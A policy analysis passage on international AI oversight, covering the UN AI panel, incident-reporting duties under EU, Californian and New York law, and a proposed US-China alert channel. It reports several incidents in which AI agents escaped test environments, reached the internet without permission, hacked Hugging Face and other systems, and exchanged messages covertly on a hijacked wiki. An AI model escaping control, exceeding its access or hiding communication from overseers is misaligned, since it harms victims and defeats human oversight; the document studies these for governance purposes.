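Both bodies depend on governments, though neither takes orders from them. The UN panel's members have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source, but states voted on their appointment, and staff from UN agencies served as rapporteurs. Tucker, Dignum and others say in the title of a Tech Policy Press article, listed by Tanner and colleagues, that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". A British government institute provides part of the Safety Report's secretariat. The Safety Report's writers probably have more freedom over their text, while the UN panel has a better claim to speak for the whole world.

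Neither body can make a company hand over unpublished data, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment in November 2026. A review of frontier risks would need that evidence. Even government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations report. A company that reviews a draft of the Safety Report can correct a mistake without revealing how it knows the draft is wrong.

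Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise complained that they could see little of how frontier companies manage risks internally beyond what the companies publish. They suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. This separation would help evaluators more than the two review bodies, which could not easily cite confidential evidence in a public report.

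### How quickly a finding ages

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. At that pace, a report can quickly become outdated, and this one relied on evidence from before December 2025.

The UN panel's report includes data from METR on how quickly such figures rise. Since October 2024, the length of software task that leading models can complete has doubled about every 4.6 months. If the half-hour figure grew at that rate, its value after *t* months would be

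L = 30 minutes × 2^(t ÷ 4.6)

When the report came out in February, about two months after the cut-off, L was already about 41 minutes. By the Geneva meeting in July, seven months after the cut-off, it was about 86 minutes, nearly three times the published figure.

The result depends on the doubling time, which the panel's summary gives as four to seven months. That range would put the July figure between 60 and 101 minutes. METR counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time, which is a looser standard than "reliably", so the calculation assumes that performance on both standards improves at the same pace. Even with a seven-month doubling time, an official who relied on the February figure in July would have underestimated the length of these tasks by half.

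Other findings last longer, such as the fact that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. But findings about new abilities go out of date fastest, and governments need these most for early warning.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the Safety Report, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were adding a shorter "Key Update" to the 2025 edition because the field moved too fast for a single annual report. The UN panel can issue briefs between its reports, and it wrote its first report in about three months. That report still had to use some old results. It cites a test in which AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, and warns that models have improved since, so the result is a minimum for what they can do now.

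### The comparison with the climate panel

Ho and colleagues used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the precedent for an international commission on frontier AI. Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and like the UN's AI panel, it reviews existing research without prescribing policy.

The IPCC gives governments a much larger role. Before it publishes a major assessment, government delegates approve the summary line by line. This is slow, and delegates can weaken the wording, but governments find it hard to dismiss a sentence they have approved. Neither AI body has such a procedure. If the UN panel adopted one, the US and Chinese governments could each delay findings about their own countries' companies.

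Climate scientists also have better access to what they study. They can measure atmospheric temperatures and gases without permission from an oil company, and other teams can repeat the measurements. The most advanced AI models belong to private companies, and outsiders often cannot examine them before release. Much of the evidence an AI panel reviews therefore comes from the companies it is assessing, or from evaluators who needed the companies' consent.

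The IPCC's timetable is even harder to copy. The IPCC completes a major assessment roughly every six years, and the planet warms by a small fraction of a degree in that time. At a doubling time of 4.6 months, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows about sixfold in a year. The IPCC is a good precedent for a permanent scientific body that many governments trust, but AI needs a faster one with better access to evidence.

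### Why a consensus review cannot give warning

A consensus review gives delegates from countries with no AI experts the same account of the evidence that American or Chinese officials get. It distinguishes between well-documented harms, such as those from AI-generated media, and risks that researchers infer from laboratory studies or theory. It can also give rival governments a common vocabulary. Chinese AI law uses the Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

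The procedures that make a review trustworthy also make it unsuitable for early warning. The first sign of a new danger may be a single, possibly confidential result inside a company or a government laboratory. Reviewers have to wait for publication, compare the result with other studies and find wording that most of them can accept. These steps protect governments from false alarms, but a warning system has to risk some because the danger may arrive before everyone agrees.

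In July 2026, for example, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people while Britain's institute was testing its hacking abilities. The UN panel had published its preliminary report on 1 July, and its next full report was not due until 2027.

The panel is free to write more frequent briefs, which would reduce the delay. The topics it has announced so far include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. But briefs can only get evidence to ministers sooner once it has been published. They cannot make a developer publish sooner, and the panel's mandate gives it no power to test a model or require a company to report what went wrong.

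## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the laws on reporting

Unlike the UN panel, the European Union and California can make a company report an incident, but only in certain circumstances. An incident is an event in which an AI model causes or nearly causes serious harm or escapes its developer's control. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The damage was limited, but OpenAI had lost control of its models, and other governments depended on the company to tell them.

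### Who knew, and when

OpenAI had a warning in late May. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August, reports that one of the company's teams saw agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for other agents. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of this. They made repairs and restarted the tests, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

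Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and said it had informed law enforcement agencies. It did not know whose model was responsible. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the local police.

OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July and connected its own models to the break-in the next day. On 21 July, it publicly identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model (OpenAI, 2026).

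| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service | OpenAI's security staff, who miss its wider significance |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently no one yet |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, goes to the police and publishes | Police and public, but not the source |
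| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion | OpenAI |
| By 21 July | OpenAI tells the European Commission and Hugging Face, and publishes | Everyone, in outline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report | Everyone, in more detail |

In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes Commission officials who said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before the public learned of them. (Anthropic had announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during tests.) OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July, so the Commission probably learned of its incident only about a day before the public did.

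It is less clear when the US government found out. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. The Office of the National Cyber Director and OpenAI had not answered similar questions when the article appeared on 23 July. OpenAI's July statement and August account do not name any authority that the company informed. The July statement mentions Britain's AI Security Institute, but only in connection with its earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU may therefore have known before the British government, and possibly before the US government.

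### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places two reporting duties on companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe. One is to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or when the company knows that it will. The Commission therefore learns that a powerful model exists before anything has gone wrong. But the Act regulates models that companies put on the market, so it probably doesn't require them to report a model built only for internal research. OpenAI says that a model of that kind, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the July attack.

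The other duty is to report serious incidents. The rule, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires companies to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, and where appropriate to national authorities. Companies must describe the incident and possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

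The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. The count starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company can add details in later reports. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code but Meta did not.

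The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Until then it could only engage with companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The first major amendment to the Act came into force that summer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), but it did not delay these powers.

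### Whether the EU duty applied in July

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the July incident. One difficulty is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes as covering a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Hugging Face lost some internal data and credentials but found no tampering with its public models. An incident like this is hard to fit into any of the categories, although the code's separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters meant companies to report serious ones.

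The other difficulty is that the incident happened during testing. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on it. Küsters points out that developers run the most demanding tests of a model's abilities before release, so the exemption covers the period when they are most likely to discover something alarming.

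The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so its developer had duties. OpenAI's August account gives this argument some support. The unreleased model led the attack, but agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that the incident was reportable, and warns that future incidents may not be.

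The argument that OpenAI had to report seems stronger, but only because a released model took part. If the unreleased model had acted alone, Küsters would probably be right. The disagreement did not matter much this time, because OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office anyway.

### The Californian and New York laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Unlike the European rules, it also covers unreleased models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

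New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline, requiring large developers to report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the amended Act takes effect only in January 2027, so it did not apply in July 2026.

Both states and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the definition's four categories require at least an actual bodily injury. The remaining category requires that the model use deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and that the episode demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 people dead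 or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena are unsure whether the July incident met any of the conditions. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but early accounts did not show whether they tried to hide that they had done so. The test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled environment, so an attack on a real company probably fell outside its design. The risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

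OpenAI's August account makes that last condition easier to meet. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that its models now present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", so it would struggle to argue in court that the incident revealed no additional danger. The evidence of deception is weaker. After OpenAI staff described the case at a security conference in August, Küsters concluded that concealment had not been the main problem.

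If a law requires a company to settle such questions before it reports, many of the events that governments want to know about will go unreported. Often only an investigation can show whether a model was deceptive or merely persistent, and officials cannot investigate an event that nobody has reported. Even when the state laws apply, they require little more than a date and a short summary.

Booth quotes Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state legislature, as saying that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure of the July incident. Bores says the final version "allows companies to hide events like this" because OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z lobbied for changes.

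### Federal law

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Booth wrote that no law had compelled the company to make it. The federal government has not filled the gap that the state laws leave. The White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary. General data breach laws mostly put duties on the organisation that loses the data, in this case Hugging Face, not on the developer whose model took it.

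According to Soares, US lawmakers want developers to have a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk. That could help a company contain an incident, but it would not by itself inform anyone outside the company. Faegre Drinker's briefing mentions a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. It also mentions a call from the head of Google DeepMind for a dedicated oversight body.

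### Deadlines in the July case

If each law had applied, and its reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Law | Recipient | Report due | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 25 July | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
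| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (not yet in force) | Department of Financial Services | 23 July | $1 million, then $3 million |

According to the Commission, OpenAI met the European deadline with several days to spare. The starting date matters more than the number of days allowed. If a law had required OpenAI to report what its team saw in late May, even a 15-day deadline would have expired around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew of no harm to anyone outside the company at that point, so none of these laws clearly required a report.

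### Passing reports to other governments

Under these rules, the Commission was the only authority outside the United States entitled to receive a report directly. Other governments would have needed someone to pass it on to them.

California's law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. It lets the state share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, but does not mention foreign governments. Developers must also send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena criticise the limits that some state laws place on sharing such information, arguing that the federal government is better placed than state agencies to act on national security threats.

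The AI Act allows more sharing with other countries. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but Article 78(5) lets the Commission and EU member states exchange it with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. A British or Japanese regulator could receive an incident report about an American company from the Commission only if such an agreement were in place. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to sign one because the AI Office may soon hold information about American companies that would help protect the American public.

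In the July case, this would have given other governments about a day's extra notice, because OpenAI published so quickly. It would matter far more if a company told the AI Office about an incident but kept it from the public. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but a government without an agreement may then never learn that a report exists.

### Sharing, reporting and response

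The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants policymakers to stop treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one activity. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as an ongoing exchange of findings and warnings, usually voluntary and in several directions. It defines incident reporting as formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually required by law, and incident response as the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

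The July case illustrates all three. If OpenAI had warned other developers in late May that its agents had found ways onto the internet, that would have been information sharing. OpenAI's notice to the Commission was incident reporting. Hugging Face carried out incident response when it shut the attackers out, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials.

That response did not depend on any report. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. No reporting law addresses this problem. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers.

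The Forum warns against defining incidents too broadly. Regulators who get a report of every anomaly may overlook the serious ones, and companies may stop sharing early warnings with one another if that triggers a legal duty to report. The Forum prefers to leave near misses and "precursor events" to voluntary channels. Its members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities since March 2025, and the Forum says this has already led to safety improvements.

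These drawbacks are real, but the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to report. OpenAI saw a precursor event in May, and under the Forum's approach governments would have heard about it only if the company chose to tell them. So far the Forum has tested its sharing agreement only among its members, and it is still exploring how to include governments.

The Forum is more persuasive about timing. It argues that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that a company already understands the cause. OpenAI took 37 days from 20 July to publish its explanation. Where a full report would get in the way of containing the incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a brief notice at first and the details later. They would also require reports when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposes a security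 failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. A brief notice takes little work, so a law can require one even for an event that turns out to be minor.

### The demand for full records

On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked for the full records of the agents' actions so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as saying that "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

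Each company held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events showing what the agents did in its systems. OpenAI had the agents' instructions and written reasoning, which could help explain why they did it. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more detail and that it had promised a technical report without giving a date. Days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven short points to its earlier statement, according to another Fortune article.

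OpenAI had good reasons not to publish everything. The records of a successful attack contain stolen passwords and instructions for repeating the attack, including on software that other companies may not have fixed yet. Hugging Face was also careful with this material, and noted that using its own model had kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Publishing long records of a model's reasoning also carries a commercial risk, because they could reveal how its developer trains it and a rival could use them for distillation.

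However, security and trade secrecy do not justify withholding the records from everyone. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behaviour independently, and the two organisations published their own findings on 26 August. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, reports METR's finding that more than 700 agents took part in the attack. A government could receive the full records in the same way, under a duty of confidentiality, while the public gets an edited version. But OpenAI chose its investigators and agreed the terms with them, whereas a regulator with legal powers could decide for itself what to ask for.

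The voluntary disclosures eventually answered several of the questions Arnold and Llerena had raised in July, including whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it had when the technical report appeared five weeks later.

### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

Companies and governments could exchange reports more easily if they used the same definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, and that the many proposals for new systems had goals that differed and sometimes conflicted. A system meant to help officials respond quickly needs short deadlines and few details, while one meant to help researchers learn from failures can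 allow more time for a fuller account.

The OECD has proposed common definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In 2025 the OECD also proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident.

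These definitions are similar to the EU's but broader. They cover development, including the testing of unreleased models, and they do not require the disruption of infrastructure to be serious and irreversible. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, lists the July case as an incident because a malfunction during testing led directly to a cyberattack. What OpenAI saw in May would probably have counted as a hazard. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view, and the definitions do not oblige anyone to report.

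Each government would still decide which incidents are serious enough to require a report. But a shared definition could let regulators in different countries compare cases and recognise when two companies have had the same failure, as OpenAI and Anthropic did within weeks of each other.

### Incidents that the developer misses

All of these laws depend on the developer noticing what its models have done. In September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to exchange about 18,000 messages. The Next Web points out that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught it, although OpenAI's leaders knew of it some weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

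The incident shows how hard it is to apply a deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying on 7 September that the Commission had received a report from OpenAI. Regnier would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported without undue delay. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contradicts him by listing the wiki among the incidents that OpenAI had not reported. The Commission's own statement is better evidence that a report exists, but the report may have come only after the researchers' discovery.

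Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another case, in which independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of attempted hacking. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. The Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be, so OpenAI could do this without obviously breaking the law.

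According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office has been able since 2 August to demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures, and in serious cases it can ask a company to withdraw a model from the market. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's attacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

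The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that such requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts internal testing outside the AI Office's authority. The office also has few people for the work. In July it had 34 staff on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission's request for 38 more still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

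## The alert channel between the United States and China

None of the American or European reporting laws requires anyone to tell the Chinese government about an AI incident. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Their presidents met again in November, but by early December neither government had publicly explained how the channel would work.

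### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had tried talks before. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold official discussions on AI, although a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023) noted that neither side had made clear what form the discussions would take. The two sides then held one session, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI questions. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, and the Chinese about limits on chip sales.

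The subject came up again in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Five days later, a Chinese spokesperson confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). According to Stan (2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*), the two governments had signed nothing by mid-September.

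On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The talks were mainly about trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence. But according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent concentrated that weekend on creating the incident channel.

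Xi arrived in Washington three days later. According to the Chinese account cited in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump said he would leave American regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and Greer reported "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). But late on the last night of the visit, the White House released a fact sheet announcing both the dialogue and the channel.

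Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), drawing on the Treasury's text, reported that either country could use the channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models. Bessent did not commit to slowing development.

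Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on chips. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

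The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This narrower rule might not cover a drone's choice of target or an automated cyberattack, which the broader one would.

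Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put that one in writing.

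### "Superintelligence" and "AI"

The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, whereas most writing about AI uses superintelligence to mean a system far more capable than any human. Trump coined this usage after complaining on social media about the term "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes the September texts of both governments.

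| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, Berkowitz reports, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference is only stylistic if both terms mean the same thing. It would matter if an American official later argued that an "SI incident" had to involve a model of exceptional ability, while the Chinese wording could cover anything from a runaway frontier model to a fault in a self-driving car. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it, according to BigGo Finance.

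The governments also describe the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*). But when a reporter asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a Chinese spokesperson said the UN should remain the main channel (Beijing Review, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

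### What is known about the channel

The channel will connect the two governments directly and is meant to give prompt warning of serious incidents. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but neither government has said whether it will carry speech or text.

The governments have not said who will staff the channel, and this choice affects how useful it can be. Finance and trade officials led the New York talks. They have access to their leaders, but an officer who receives an alert at night also needs to reach people who can recognise an attack and block it. EconoTimes found no public information on staffing, on which incidents would count or on what either side should do after an alert. Neither government has publicly listed what a message must contain or stated any duty to reply.

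By early December there was also no public sign that the channel was working or that either government had used it. In his November speech, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides were establishing.

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a working session of the officials who would have to settle the practical details.

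### Three older warning systems

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963. The link used teleprinters because written messages give leaders time to think and reduce mistakes in translation. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent regular test messages. The governments promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to their leaders, but set no rules on when to write or whether to answer.

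The link proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. An AI alert would also be meant to explain an alarming event before the other side misreads it.

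The nuclear risk reduction centres, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, handle more routine business. Staff in Washington and Moscow work around the clock and use fixed formats to send the notices that arms control treaties require. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, including the launch area and the expected area of impact. These exchanges can continue when relations are bad. Russia stopped sending data under the New START treaty in 2023 but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches.

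The third system followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until more than two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to notify others of an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and affect safety there. The country must then describe the cause, if known, how the accident is likely to develop, and the protective measures it has taken.

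| | Hotline (1963) | Risk reduction centres (1987) | Accident convention (1986) | AI channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Operators who pass messages to the leaders | Duty officers, around the clock | National contact points, available at all times | Not public |
| When to send a message | Leaders decide | Treaties specify the events | A release that may affect another country | "Serious incidents", undefined |
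| Contents | Anything | Fixed formats | A list of required facts | Not public |
| Reply | No duty | Depends on the treaty | Prompt answers to affected countries' questions, as far as practicable | Not public |

The convention is the best guide to what an AI alert should contain, and the risk reduction centres are the best guide to staffing the channel. The United States and China have both joined the convention, so they already accept a duty to warn foreign governments about an accident at home. The convention does not require them to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and they would probably insist on a similar exception for military AI.

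Radiation is easier to trace than a cyberattack, however. Scientists outside the Soviet Union could tell from the fallout that a reactor had failed, and use the wind to estimate where. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the victim could tell that an AI system was responsible but not whose it was. A government would therefore have a better chance of hiding an AI accident than a nuclear one, and less reason to report it.

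### Calls that Chinese officials did not answer

Chinese officials have repeatedly failed to take American calls during military crises. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. The American crew landed in China, and for hours the US ambassador could not reach anyone senior. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. But in 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said that American calls on a hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

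Analysts offer several explanations for China's silence. Chinese officers may lack authority to say anything until the party leadership agrees on a position. Beijing also uses silence as a protest, as in August 2022, when it cancelled several military talks after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Some Chinese strategists believe that reliable hotlines would encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

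The record is not entirely bad. China gave the United States some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The two sides also agreed at the 2026 Washington summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

In past crises, American officials mostly called to demand an explanation or to discuss an encounter that had already angered Beijing. Chinese officials would have more reason to answer a call warning them that an American model is attacking Chinese computers, because the warning would be useful to them. If Washington called to ask whether a Chinese model was behind an attack on an American power company, the call could easily go unanswered again. A written system would help in both cases, because a duty officer can accept a message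 and pass it on without speaking for the government.

### A runaway model, and the first message

An incident similar to those the channel is meant for has already happened, though not between the United States and China. According to EconoTimes, in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a health statistics service run by the Australian government while the company was training and testing it internally. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records.

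Now suppose that a model under test in California escapes its developer's control and starts breaking into computers at a Chinese port. The company notices and tells the US government, which sends this message:

> At about 02:00 GMT today, an AI model under test at a company in California escaped the company's control. It is breaking into port-management software, including on computers in Ningbo. No US government agency ordered or assisted this. The company has shut down every copy it has found, but others may still be running. We attach a list of the internet addresses they are using. You may block these without consulting us. We do not yet know how the model escaped. We will send an update by 12:00 GMT.

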